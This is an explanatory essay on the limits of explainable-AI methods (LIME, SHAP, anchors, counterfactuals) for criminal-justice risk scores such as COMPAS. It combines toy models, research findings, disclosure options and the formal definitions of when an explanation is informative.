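# The limits of explainable AI for high-stakes decisions: what disclosure of decision measures can and cannot show

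## Risk scores in criminal justice and the demand for reasons

Before an American judge sentences a person convicted of a felony, a probation officer usually interviews the defendant and writes a pre-sentence report covering the offense, criminal record, family, work and drug use. In some courts the report also includes a risk score. A computer program uses facts about the defendant to rate the chance, perhaps as "high", that police will arrest this person again within a few years. The judge and the defense lawyer both see the rating, but with some of these programs neither can see how it was calculated.

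A risk assessment tool is a questionnaire or program that turns information about a person into a score for the chance of a later event, such as rearrest. People who object to unexplained scores propose two remedies. One is explainable AI, the branch of computer science that tries to work out why a model gave the output it did. The other, more modest remedy is to tell the defendant which pieces of information the tool used. How much either can help depends on how the tools work, and most of the tools in use are simpler than the phrase "AI in the courtroom" suggests.

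### What goes in and what comes out

Yeung and Harkens (2023), in *How do 'technical' design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools*, date statistical estimates of offenders' risk to the late 1920s, when Ernest Burgess studied which Illinois prisoners succeeded on parole. The inputs have changed little since then. Warren, Ballard and Anderson (2026), in *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice*, a report from the research institute RAND, list prior arrests, charges, convictions, age and history under supervision, plus a few indicators of behavior. Each input is a measure (computer scientists say "feature"). The output is a probability, or a category such as low, medium or high.

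Risk scores predict different events depending on the decision. At a bail hearing, the score predicts whether the defendant will miss court or commit a crime before trial. At sentencing and parole, it predicts recidivism, meaning new offending after the present case. Probation services use scores to decide how closely to watch someone, and prisons use them to anticipate violence inside. Warren and colleagues name three widely used tools: the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which courts use before trial; the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), which typically guides treatment; and COMPAS.

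Michigan uses COMPAS at several of these points. According to the Michigan Department of Corrections' *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation Report* (2017), staff have completed an assessment with every pre-sentence report since February 2014. The assessment separately rates the chance of arrest for a violent felony and for a non-violent felony within three years. The department combines the two ratings to set a level of supervision, and a separate version of the tool informs parole decisions. Under the department's stated policy, the results shape the supervision plan but do not drive the choice between recommending prison and recommending a sentence in the community. In a pilot in Kalamazoo County, staff wrote the defendant's needs, such as drug treatment or stable housing, into almost 350 reports. Both judges involved wrote that the additions had not changed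 their sentences but had helped them fit probation conditions to the person. These are the judges' own impressions, which are weaker evidence than a comparison of sentences would be.

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is the tool at the center of most of the public argument. The company Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed it in 1998. An officer fills in a questionnaire from official records and an interview, and the software combines the answers into scales, some of which describe needs while others predict offenses. A sample result sheet from Northpointe shows a row of bars, each running from 1 to 10, with violence, recidivism and failure to appear at the top. In its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), the company counts 1 to 4 as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. These numbers are ranks, not probabilities. A 4 means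 that about 30 percent of a comparison group of offenders look less risky and 60 percent look more so. The company's own table shows 25 items behind the general recidivism score and 28 behind the violence score, far fewer than the 137 factors that news reports often cite, as in The Asia Business Daily's *AI Algorithms with Opaque Decision Processes*. COMPAS became famous in May 2016, when *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) accused it of bias against Black defendants, a charge that the company disputes.

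### Why the scores are hard to see into

A model is opaque when its workings are secret or too complex for a person to follow. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar traces opacity to three sources. The simplest is secrecy, where a company owns the tool and will not show it. The second is complexity, since a system can be open to inspection and still be too large for any one person to take in. The third is machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past data instead of following rules that a person wrote. The resulting model may relate billions of quantities to one another, with sudden jumps and reversals, so even an expert with full access cannot put into words why it gave a particular answer.

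Lazar's example of secrecy is COMPAS, and secrecy is nearly the whole problem with its risk scores. A note in the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* describes both recidivism scales as linear equations. The software multiplies each measure by a fixed weight, which determines how much the measure raises or lowers the score, and adds up the results. A person could do this on paper. An older commentary from the Washington think tank R Street, *When it comes to criminal justice AI, we need transparency and accountability*, makes the same point about the field more broadly. It says that the PSA can be calculated by hand in a short time, that COMPAS appears simple enough to calculate by hand too, and that neither depends on a neural network, a kind of model in which training sets a vast number of weights that no person chose. A sum with five terms is hard to reconcile with Lazar's claim that computational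 tools are "invariably too complex" for any one person to understand fully, even when they are disclosed.

Much of explainable AI exists to deal with models that nobody can read. Applied to COMPAS, those methods would only estimate a short formula that the company could publish. Outside researchers have already tried to reconstruct it. Because the problem is secrecy, the remedy is publication, and the obstacles are trade-secret law and the terms of government contracts rather than any mathematical difficulty.

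Criminal justice agencies could come to rely more on machine learning, because they want accuracy and Yeung and Harkens grant that it can predict significantly more accurately than conventional statistics. Yeung and Harkens also think that its power and complexity magnify the danger of error and injustice. Warren and colleagues group old point scores and newer learned models under one heading, while noting a continuing dispute over whether risk assessment tools count as AI. Classifying a tool as AI does little to settle whether a defendant can understand its score. Defendants can't see how a secret point score or a published neural network reached its result, but disclosure would help only those facing the point score, since the network is already public.

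### Explanation and justification

Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* uses an imaginary man of 51 to show why violence scores sometimes surprise probation officers. He was first arrested at 33 and has five past arrests, including two for assault, one for domestic violence and one for a weapons offense. His violence score is 3, which is low. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, his score would be 8, which is high.

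The younger man's score is easy to explain, because youth and an early first arrest push it up. An explanation shows why the model gave this output, whereas a justification must show why it is right to act on it. Acting on the score is harder to justify here, because the two men have the same history of violence. If a court watches the younger man more closely because of his score, it does so because of his age and the age at which police first arrested him.

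Northpointe answers that age is one of the best predictors of violent reoffending, and that car insurers reason the same way about young drivers. The comparison holds for the arithmetic but is weaker for the decision, since an insurer raises a premium and a court can take away someone's liberty. In the same guide, the company also writes that risk assessment is about the behavior of groups and "not about prediction at the individual level". Yeung and Harkens object that the models rest on correlations, without an understanding of causes, which they regard as a dangerous basis for decisions about a person's rights. These points don't prove that a parole board is wrong to look at a score, but they do mean that its reason for relying on one has to come from somewhere other than the formula.

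Lazar makes a similar distinction between a causal explanation, which traces the procedure behind an act, and a normative one, which gives the reasons for it. Lazar nonetheless thinks that officials owe the public explanations, because people subject to power should be able to tell whether those who hold it are following the rules, and they cannot do so without explanations. What counts as a good enough explanation depends on who is asking and why. No single document serves everyone, because a defendant may want to find a mistake, a judge wants to know how far to trust the score, and a legislator wants to know whether the state should use the tool at all.

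### Four levels of disclosure

The violence score makes a convenient specimen, because Northpointe has published its skeleton:

$$\text{score} = -w\cdot\text{age} \;-\; w\cdot\text{age at first arrest} \;+\; w\cdot\text{history of violence} \;+\; w\cdot\text{vocation/education} \;+\; w\cdot\text{history of noncompliance}$$

The company writes all five weights as $w$, but explains that the size of each weight reflects how strongly that measure was associated with new violent offenses in its data. An agency or vendor could disclose four things about a score like this.

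1. **The list of measures.** Here it has five entries. Northpointe goes slightly beyond a bare list by printing the plus and minus signs, so a reader learns that being older lowers the score, but not by how much.
2. **The values recorded for this person.** For the imaginary man these include his age, 51, his age at first arrest, 33, and his ratings for violence, schooling and work, and noncompliance. Someone who knows the facts can check them. The example itself shows the need: the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* rates the man's problems with work and education as medium, then states a few lines later that he has none.
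3. **The weights and the rule.** This means a number in place of every $w$, together with the steps that turn the sum into a rank from 1 to 10. Those steps are easy to overlook. COMPAS has eight comparison groups, such as men on probation or women in jail, and the agency chooses which to use, so the same answers can produce a different rank in a different office.
4. **The data and tests behind the rule.** Whose records did the developers use, what counted as failure, and how often is the score wrong, and for whom? Northpointe reports accuracy figures between 0.65 and 0.74 from seven studies, most of them by its own researchers. The figure is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than one who did not, and coin-tossing would give 0.5.

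An agency can disclose these in any order. Northpointe has published the list, the conversion from sums to ranks for one comparison group, and a good deal about its tests, but has withheld the weights. In its commentary, R Street called for vendors to disclose much more, making their source code, weights and anonymized training data public as a condition of selling to the government.

### Adoption in 2026

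Warren and colleagues call risk assessment and prediction the most mature and widely deployed class of AI in criminal justice, but note that comprehensive figures on adoption are scarce. According to an archived page from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), risk assessment tools are in use in almost every US state, though that may be out of date. American courts have been warier of newer AI. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) describe the courts' approach as cautious and fragmented, and attribute this partly to concerns raised by early experience with risk assessment tools.

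The main American attempt at common standards is voluntary guidance from the Council on Criminal Justice, a policy organization that launched a task force on AI with RAND in June 2025. In March 2026 the task force released a guide for agencies deciding whether to adopt a tool. Agencies were already using AI to classify people and predict violence, according to the accompanying release (Council on Criminal Justice, 2026). The Council's *Critical Case Studies* (2026), published in September, include one on classification in state prisons. The RAND report for the task force, by Warren and colleagues, goes furthest on disclosure. They recommend that courts disclose in their findings when AI informs a judicial or prosecutorial outcome, and that defense counsel have full access to the tool and the reasoning.

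Michigan has disclosed little about its newest project. Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, reported that the state would start testing a new system for assigning men's security levels on December 1, built with the nonprofit Recidiviz. Officials expect its predictions of violence to be about 30 percent more accurate. In their announcement, they did not call the system AI or explain how they arrived at that figure. They also did not disclose what information the system will use, so the public does not yet have even a list of measures.

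National institutions are leading South Korea's move toward AI in criminal justice. In August 2025, an advisory panel recommended bringing AI gradually into criminal trials and sentencing, provided that it proved fair and reliable and judges kept the final review (MLex, *AI may be used to support trial sentencing, South Korea panel advises*, 2025). That December, the Supreme Court adopted a staged Judicial AI Roadmap, whose tasks include improving the sentencing system and assessing recidivism. *Inside Korea's plan for AI-aided prisons* (Jung, 2026) describes the prison service's planned system for spotting warning signs of violence, self-harm and escape, with parole decisions left to people.

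Korean research may not be ready for the roadmap. Choi and Oh (2026), in *Governing adjudication with AI*, reviewed the country's work on predicting court judgments and found no study written jointly by an engineer and a lawyer, and no legal study that evaluated a Korean model. Before any deployment, they want simple, readable models with feature attribution, which gives each measure a share of the credit for one output. They suggest SHAP and LIME, the two best-known methods in explainable AI. Both give the defendant a post-hoc explanation, which is an estimate, made afterwards by a separate procedure, of what influenced the model's output.

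## How explanations of opaque models are computed and where they mislead

SHAP and LIME, the methods that Choi and Oh suggest for Korean courts, work without access to a model's internals. A technician runs the model many times on altered versions of one person's record and records how the score changes. Anchors and counterfactual explanations, which are also widely used, work in much the same way. A company can therefore supply any of the four while keeping its model secret, which is a large part of their appeal. All four are local, meaning that they explain one person's score rather than the whole model.

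Two toy models make it easier to see what each method returns. Both take in two yes/no measures, whether the defendant is under 25 and whether the defendant has a prior arrest. Each measure holds for half the population, and knowing one gives no clue to the other. The models turn them into these risks of rearrest:

| Defendant | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25, prior arrest | 60% | 60% |
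| Under 25, no prior arrest | 20% | 30% |
| 25 or over, prior arrest | 20% | 30% |
| 25 or over, no prior arrest | 20% | 0% |

Suppose a defendant is under 25 and has a prior arrest on file, and both models put the risk at 60 percent. The court treats any risk above 25 percent as high. The defendant says the arrest is a clerical error and belongs to someone else. Correcting the record would lower the score to 20 percent under Model A, which is below the threshold, but only to 30 percent under Model B, which is still high. Before having a lawyer pursue the correction, the defendant would like to know whether it would change the classification.

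### LIME: a simple model near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. A model that is too tangled to describe as a whole may still behave simply close to one case, much as a short stretch of a curve looks straight. LIME takes in the model, the person's record and a rule for how alike two records are. It then goes through four steps:

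1. Make many altered copies of the record, changing some of its measures at random.
2. Run the model on every copy and note the score.
3. Count the copies that resemble the original heavily and the others lightly.
4. Pick a handful of measures and find the weighted sum of them that best reproduces the scores.

The output is that handful of measures, each with a positive or negative weight. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

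$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the opaque model, $x$ is the person and $z$ is an altered copy. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the copy gets less like the person, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity, in practice a cap on the number of measures. With 5,000 copies, the procedure took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one output of a model made of 1,000 decision trees.

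LIME has exposed a flaw in a model that could not be found from its accuracy figure alone. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a model that sorted messages from online discussion groups into Christianity and atheism and classified 94 percent of unseen messages correctly. LIME showed that the model was relying on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those came from the atheism group. It helped that the readers of the explanation were in the position of people building the model, who could check the messages themselves.

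LIME recovers toy Model B exactly, at 30 points for each measure, because that model is already a sum. Model A is not a sum, so LIME's result depends on how quickly the weight given to copies falls as they become less similar. If all four combinations count equally, the best-fitting sum gives 20 points to each measure. The defendant would then expect the correction to lower the score from 60 to 40, which is still high, but the score would actually fall to 20. If only the nearest copies count, each measure gets close to 40 points. The sum then correctly predicts the effect of this correction, but it gives an older person with no arrests a risk of about minus 20 percent. The person running LIME has to choose how wide the neighborhood should be, because Model A does not determine it.

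Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful LIME explanation may not exist if the model is highly nonlinear even near the case in question. They suggest measuring how well LIME's simple model fits and showing that figure to the user. A defendant who receives a LIME explanation without that figure cannot tell whether the fit is good.

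### SHAP: sharing out the credit

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method based on game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among players whose contributions depend on one another. SHAP treats the measures as the players and the gap between a person's score and the average score as the winnings. It uses the model, the person's record and a reference group that supplies the average to calculate a number for each measure. These numbers add up to the gap.

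To find a measure's share, imagine revealing the person's measures one at a time and updating the expected score at each step. How much a measure moves the expectation can depend on what has already come out, so SHAP averages over every possible order:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the full set of measures, $S$ is any set that leaves out measure $i$, and $v(S)$ is a person's expected score when we know only their measures in $S$. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the measures in $S$ come before $i$.

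Under Model A, the expected risk with nothing known about the defendant is 30 percent, the population average. Learning that the defendant is under 25 raises it to 40, because half of the people under 25 have a prior arrest and score 60, while the other half score 20. Learning of a prior arrest then raises it to 60. Age therefore adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, an average of 15. The arrest also averages 15, by the same reasoning. Under Model B, the expected risk rises from 30 to 45 to 60 whichever measure comes first, so each measure again averages 15 points.

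Both models produce the same explanation, an average of 30 plus 15 for being under 25 and 15 for the prior arrest. The explanation is correct for both, but the defendant cannot tell from it whether correcting the arrest record would change the result. Subtracting the arrest's 15 points from 60 does not answer the question, because neither model gives anyone a risk of 45 percent. A SHAP value averages a feature's contribution over orderings of the features, relative to a reference group, while the defendant needs to know the effect of one particular change. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proves results of this kind for much larger classes of models.

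Lundberg and Lee's main theorem is one reason SHAP is so popular. They list properties that a fair division should have, including that the shares add up to the score and that a measure's share never falls when the model changes to depend on it more. Shapley's division is the only one with all the properties, but this holds only after someone has chosen how to compute $v(S)$.

One choice is how to fill in the measures that are still unknown. A common shortcut, which Lundberg and Lee describe as optional, treats the measures as independent. In criminal records they aren't, because older people have had more time to be arrested. With this shortcut, the average can include the model's scores for people who could hardly exist, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of convictions.

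Each factor's share of the score also depends on the reference group. Suppose the agency compares the defendant with people already on probation, of whom 90 percent have a prior arrest and half, as before, are under 25. Model B's average score rises to 42, age's share stays at 15 points, and the arrest's share drops to 3. Reading that 3 as the importance of the arrest record would badly underestimate it, because the defendant and the model are unchanged and removing the arrest would still lower the score by 30 points.

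Lundberg and Lee write, "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." For a plain weighted sum with independent measures, they show that the SHAP value is the weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the group's average. This result covers the kind of formula that Northpointe describes for COMPAS, so once the weights were public, SHAP would add only the comparison with the group's average.

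### Anchors and counterfactuals

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), by the team that had introduced LIME two years earlier, points out that a user who sees LIME's weights for one case cannot tell how far they apply to others. It proposes giving a rule instead. The rule, called an anchor, is a set of conditions under which the model's output nearly always stays the same, whatever the person's other measures are. The search starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. It tests each candidate by running the model on sampled records that satisfy it, and keeps the most promising few. A rule qualifies if its precision, the share of such records in which the output stays the same, is at least, say, 95 percent. Among qualifying rules, the method returns the one with the greatest coverage, the share of people to whom it applies.

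An anchor does distinguish the toy models. Under Model B, either being under 25 or having a prior arrest is enough to put someone above the cut-off. Under Model A, the rule has to name both. A defendant who receives the rule "under 25, therefore high risk" knows that correcting the arrest record won't help. The rule that names both conditions is less useful than it looks, because an anchor gives only conditions that are sufficient for the result, not what happens when one of them fails. A lawyer could work out the rest with two yes/no measures, but nobody could with COMPAS's 25 items.

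Ribeiro and colleagues also built models from data on people released from prison in North Carolina. According to one anchor, the model predicted rearrest for unmarried Black men with one to five prior offenses whose crime was not against property. This was a useful explanation, and they concluded that the model would be unfair if a court used it for bail. But while the anchors' average precision on this data was between 93 and 96 percent, depending on the type of model, the average anchor applied to only 1 to 7 percent of people.

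In a small experiment comparing LIME and anchors, 26 students with some training in machine learning tried to predict a model's output for new people, answering only when they felt very confident. On the recidivism data, 83 percent of their answers were right before they saw any explanation. After one explanation of either kind, the figure was about 98 percent. After a second, it was 96 percent with anchors but only 73 percent with LIME, lower than with no explanation. Each figure rests on few people, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but it is worrying that a larger share of confident answers were wrong after a second LIME explanation.

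Counterfactual explanations come closest to the defendant's question. In the form that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave them, they describe a small change in the measures that would have produced a different output. The example is a loan applicant who learns that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan. To find such a change, the method leaves the model alone and searches for an altered record $x'$ that minimizes

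$$\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

where $y'$ is the output the person wanted and $d$ measures how far the altered record is from the real one. The number $\lambda$ goes up until the altered record's score is close enough to $y'$.

For the toy defendant under Model B, a counterfactual has to change both measures. Under Model A, changing either one is enough. The risk would have been 20 percent without the prior arrest, and it would also have been 20 percent if the defendant had been 25 or over. Both counterfactuals are true and equally small, but a defendant who received only the one about age would not learn that the disputed arrest had decided the case.

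Which change counts as smallest depends on the distance measure $d$. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from college grades, an entrance exam and race. One Black student, with a college average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, had a below-average prediction. With the most obvious distance measure, the student would have had to be white, with a college average of 5.3, which is off the usual scale, and an exam score of 28.9. With the measure that Wachter and colleagues recommend, which allows for how much each input normally varies, the student would again have had to be white, but with an exam score of 33.5 and the same college average.

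Race appears in both answers, which is good evidence that the network treated this student differently because of race. But as Wachter and colleagues warn, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which the result depended. Real records also allow far more counterfactuals than the toy example does. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) found more than 100 different counterfactuals for every individual in a German credit dataset with 20 measures, with no principled way to choose among them.

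### Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to explaining opaque models at all. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019), she uses "explanation" to mean a second model built to reproduce most of the opaque model's behavior. If it reproduced all of that behavior, a court could use the explanation and discard the original. As long as the original is still needed, the two must differ somewhere, and there the explanation is wrong. If they agree for 90 percent of defendants, the explanation is wrong for one in ten, and a defendant cannot know whether he or she is among them. Rudin concludes that courts should use models simple enough to read.

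The argument against imitation models, including LIME's, is hard to fault. Ribeiro and colleagues had already accepted its premise, writing that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model. They asked only that it be faithful near the case being explained. That is reasonable, but someone then has to check that the explanation is faithful near this defendant's case, which requires running the model.

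The argument fits the other methods less well. A counterfactual is only a claim that a certain change would have altered the result, and anyone who can run the model on the changed record can check it. The SHAP values in the toy example are exact. Neither explanation is wrong, so "must be wrong" is too strong a charge, but both leave things out. An accurate explanation that omits the one relevant fact does about as little to help a defendant decide whether to contest an arrest record as an incorrect one.

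Rudin points out that a model built to explain another can match its outputs almost perfectly and still depend on different measures. Most recidivism models, for example, use age and criminal history but not race. Because both measures are correlated with race in American data, an explanatory model could predict a recidivism model's outputs fairly well using a rule that gives being Black as the reason for a predicted arrest. That rule would be a false account of how the recidivism model reached its outputs.

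Rudin considers this the main flaw in *Machine Bias*, the 2016 investigation of COMPAS. Its analysts fitted a linear model that included race to the COMPAS scores, then treated the role of race in that model as a fact about COMPAS. Rudin adds that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, which is hard to reconcile with Northpointe's description of a linear equation, and outsiders cannot determine which is right without the weights. The fitted model may well describe a real racial pattern in the scores, but it cannot show whether the pattern comes from race itself or from measures correlated with race.

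### How often explanations disagree

Data scientists often get conflicting explanations of the same model output. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method on the same output, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. To them, methods conflicted if the results differed in the top measures, the ranking of those measures, or whether a measure pushed the score up or down. Different numbers alone did not count as a conflict, since different methods use different scales.

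Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six numerical tests and applied them to six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. The other four methods are based on how sharply the output responds to tiny changes in each measure. One dataset contained seven measures for each of 4,937 defendants, who were labeled high or low risk according to their COMPAS scores. For a neural network trained on this dataset, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for several defendants, meaning that the measures one method ranked near the top tended to be near the bottom of the other's ranking.

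One of the seven measures was whether the defendant reoffended within two years, which no court could know when it received the score. The experiment therefore tests the explanation methods on realistic records but does not test a usable risk tool. Some pairs of methods did agree consistently, and on photographs the rankings from LIME and SHAP had a correlation of 0.90. The methods generally disagreed at least as much about the neural network as about a simpler statistical model, which is a concern because their purpose is to explain complex models.

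25 researchers and engineers looked at pairs of explanations for the same defendant and said which they would rely on. In 68 percent of responses, they judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. In 86 percent of responses, they either resolved the conflict with an arbitrary rule, such as sticking with a favorite method, or did not know how to resolve it.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey of these methods, argues that much of the concern about their disagreement is unwarranted. Two methods truly disagree only if they are meant to compute the same thing, with the same reference group and the same way of altering records. Often they are not, so their results should be expected to differ. In the toy example, SHAP gives each measure in Model A 15 points and LIME gives it anywhere from 20 to 40, but none of these numbers is a miscalculation.

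The reply that explanation methods disagree because they answer different questions seems mathematically right, but it is little comfort to a defendant. Bordt and colleagues anticipated this reply and turned it into an objection. They applied four methods to an income model's prediction for one person. SHAP gave a large role to the first of twelve measures, while another method gave most of the credit to the ninth. If each method answers a different question, the person who chooses the method also chooses the question, and no legal rule establishes which question the defendant is entitled to have answered. Bordt and colleagues also found that SHAP explanations of a model that was 96 percent accurate were hard to distinguish from explanations of the same kind of model trained on random labels, so a sensible-looking explanation is poor evidence that a model has learned anything.

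Several studies from 2026 keep the explanation method fixed and vary something else. Even repeating the same calculation can change the explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that LIME's results for the same person varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between repeats as SHAP's did. SHAP's results changed more than LIME's when the experimenters grouped numbers such as age into bands, a routine choice in designing risk tools. Part of that difference may come from how the study defined the comparison.

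Retraining has a similar effect. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) retrained a model 50 times on the same medical data, and the SHAP ranking of closely related measures reversed in 28 to 48 percent of comparisons. These measures were near-duplicates, such as a tumor's perimeter and area, so their order hardly matters. Prior arrests and prior convictions may overlap in the same way, but a defendant might care a great deal which ranks higher, because an arrest is not a finding of guilt.

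*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares pairs of different models that give the same prediction. Across 20 datasets, 76.8 percent of the pairs differed on at least one of the three most important measures, and 8 percent had none of the three in common. On the COMPAS data, for defendants whom both models rated high risk, the most important measure was prior convictions in a model built from many decision trees and age in a simple statistical model. Each explanation may be faithful to its own model, but which one a defendant receives depends on the developer's choice of model. A defendant who is told the main reason was prior convictions can dispute the record, while one who is told it was age has nothing to dispute.

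Two papers from 2026 each offer an approach that an agency could use to flag explanations it should not hand out. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between explanation methods to two causes, measures that depend on one another and measures whose effects combine, as they do in Model A. It then looks for groups of people for whom the methods agree. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for how stable an explanation is under small, ordinary changes, and reports widespread failures in popular methods. The tests used brain recordings, motion sensors, electricity demand and images, so the result may not carry over to criminal records.

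These problems arise without anyone trying to deceive, but a model's owner can also make its explanations misleading on purpose. Researchers have shown this on recidivism data, and *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) records it for both SHAP and LIME.

### A defense from medicine, tried in court

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that explanations should be judged by the functional understanding they give doctors rather than by their faithfulness to the model. Functional understanding is roughly the ability to predict how the system will behave and to know when to trust it. They accept that these methods only approximate what a model does but think doctors benefit anyway. They point out that scientists learn a great deal from idealized models that are strictly false, and that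 we rely on human experts' accounts of their own judgments even though those accounts often fail to match the mental process behind them.

Explanations have helped users in some studies. In a 2024 study of chest X-rays, radiologists who saw the parts of the image that had most influenced the AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions than radiologists who saw only the AI's output. Those who saw the explanations also followed the AI more often when it was right and overruled it more often when it was wrong. In other work, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its inputs. Hatherley and colleagues concede that other studies found no benefit or found harm, including more overreliance on the AI. They suggest remedies, such as showing several explanations together or making users reach their own judgment first.

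In medicine, this is a good reply to Rudin. An explanation can be wrong in places and still leave its users better off, and experiments can test whether it does. Understanding why the reply works in the clinic helps show whether it also works in court.

A radiologist can check an explanation against the X-ray and discount the output if the highlighted patch is a rib. A judge who reads that youth added 15 points to a risk score has nothing comparable to check, because the score predicts a future event. If the judge detains the defendant, no one will find out whether the defendant would have committed a crime before trial. Doctors also use the same tool on hundreds of patients and can learn where its explanations mislead, while most defendants see only one explanation.

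Bordt and colleagues separate cooperative settings, where the people giving and receiving an explanation want the same thing, from adversarial ones, where they don't. In a cooperative setting, for example, a company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer wants the doctor to catch the tool's mistakes. The paper's examples of adversarial settings include bail and sentencing, where the agency or vendor that supplies the explanation would usually prefer the score to stand, and the defendant wants grounds to challenge it. Because the supplier can choose the explanation method and its settings, it can, without lying, select an explanation that gives the defendant little to use in a challenge.

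Hatherley and colleagues themselves raise this problem in a footnote about a manager who turns down a proposal, citing the budget when the real reason is a fear of losing status. Lack of money may justify the decision, but it is a bad guide to action because finding the money would not change the manager's mind. A defendant who takes the 15 points for the prior arrest as a reason to get the record corrected, and is then assessed by Model B, is in the same position. A doctor given a misleading explanation still has other ways to reach the right diagnosis, but the defendant may have already had their only hearing.

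The comparison with human experts also weakens in court. People, surely including judges, do give unfaithful accounts of their own reasoning. But a lawyer can cross-examine an expert witness and ask what the opinion would have been without the arrest. A printed list of SHAP values doesn't show what the model's output would have been, so someone would have to rerun the model without the arrest to find out.

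The defense does apply to the less adversarial parts of the system. An agency's own analysts can use LIME to look for absurdities before they adopt a tool, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with a classifier of online discussion-group posts. A probation officer choosing between drug treatment and job training has roughly the same goal as the person on probation, and a rough account of the score may help them both. Even there, a gain measured in radiologists reading X-rays only justifies running the equivalent experiment with probation officers.

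The defendant with the disputed arrest has a more direct remedy than any of the four methods. The agency can delete the arrest and run the tool again. The result, whether 20 percent or 30 percent, needs no interpretation. Bordt and colleagues similarly conclude that outside examiners with enough access to check an explanation properly would usually do better to test the model's decisions directly. The model does not have to be simple or public for such a test, but the agency has to let the defense choose the inputs.

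## What has been proved about the limits of these explanations

Toy Models A and B have identical SHAP values for the defendant with the disputed arrest, although correcting the record changes the classification under only one of them. Theorems published since 2022 show that if a model may be complex enough, such pairs exist for practically every person, and for other explanation methods as well as SHAP. This largely answers the fair objection that anyone can build such a pair and that it proves little about real models. The theorems also show that the same methods become useful again when the model is simple and the recipient knows it. Risk assessment tools range from short sums to learned models, so each theorem's assumptions matter as much as its conclusion.

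### Counting the models that remain

Günther and colleagues begin with what the recipient already knows. A defendant might know, for example, that the tool is a decision tree, which sorts people through a chain of yes/no questions and gives everyone who reaches the same endpoint, or leaf, the same score. Call the set of all models that fit this knowledge $\mathcal{F}$. The defendant's score shrinks the set, because only models that give this person this score remain. The explanation may shrink it again:

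$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal{F}: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}$$

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}: \mathcal{E}(g,x_0)=\mathcal{E}(f,x_0)\}$$

Here $f$ is the real model, $x_0$ is the defendant's record and $\mathcal{E}(f,x_0)$ is the explanation. An explanation is *non-trivial* if it rules out at least one model.

Almost any explanation passes that test, so there is a stricter one. Draw some other people at random and list every combination of scores that the remaining models could give them. The explanation is *informative* if there is some chance that it shortens this list. In symbols, with $S$ for the random sample and $|_S$ for the scores of the people in it:

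$$\Pr_{S}\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0$$

Suppose the defendant knows that the court uses either Model A or Model B. A score of 60 percent and the SHAP values fit both models, so the SHAP explanation is trivial. The anchor "under 25, therefore high risk", if it has no exceptions, fits only Model B. It is informative because the defendant can infer from it that anyone under 25 without a prior arrest scores 30 percent, not 20.

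Gradients illustrate the gap between the two definitions. A gradient explanation gives the slope of the score, or how fast it changes as each measure moves slightly. A tree's score is flat except for sudden jumps, so the gradient is zero for practically everyone. A zero gradient rules out trees that jump exactly at this person's record, which makes the explanation non-trivial. But shifting such a jump very slightly avoids this restriction without changing anyone else's score, so the explanation is still uninformative.

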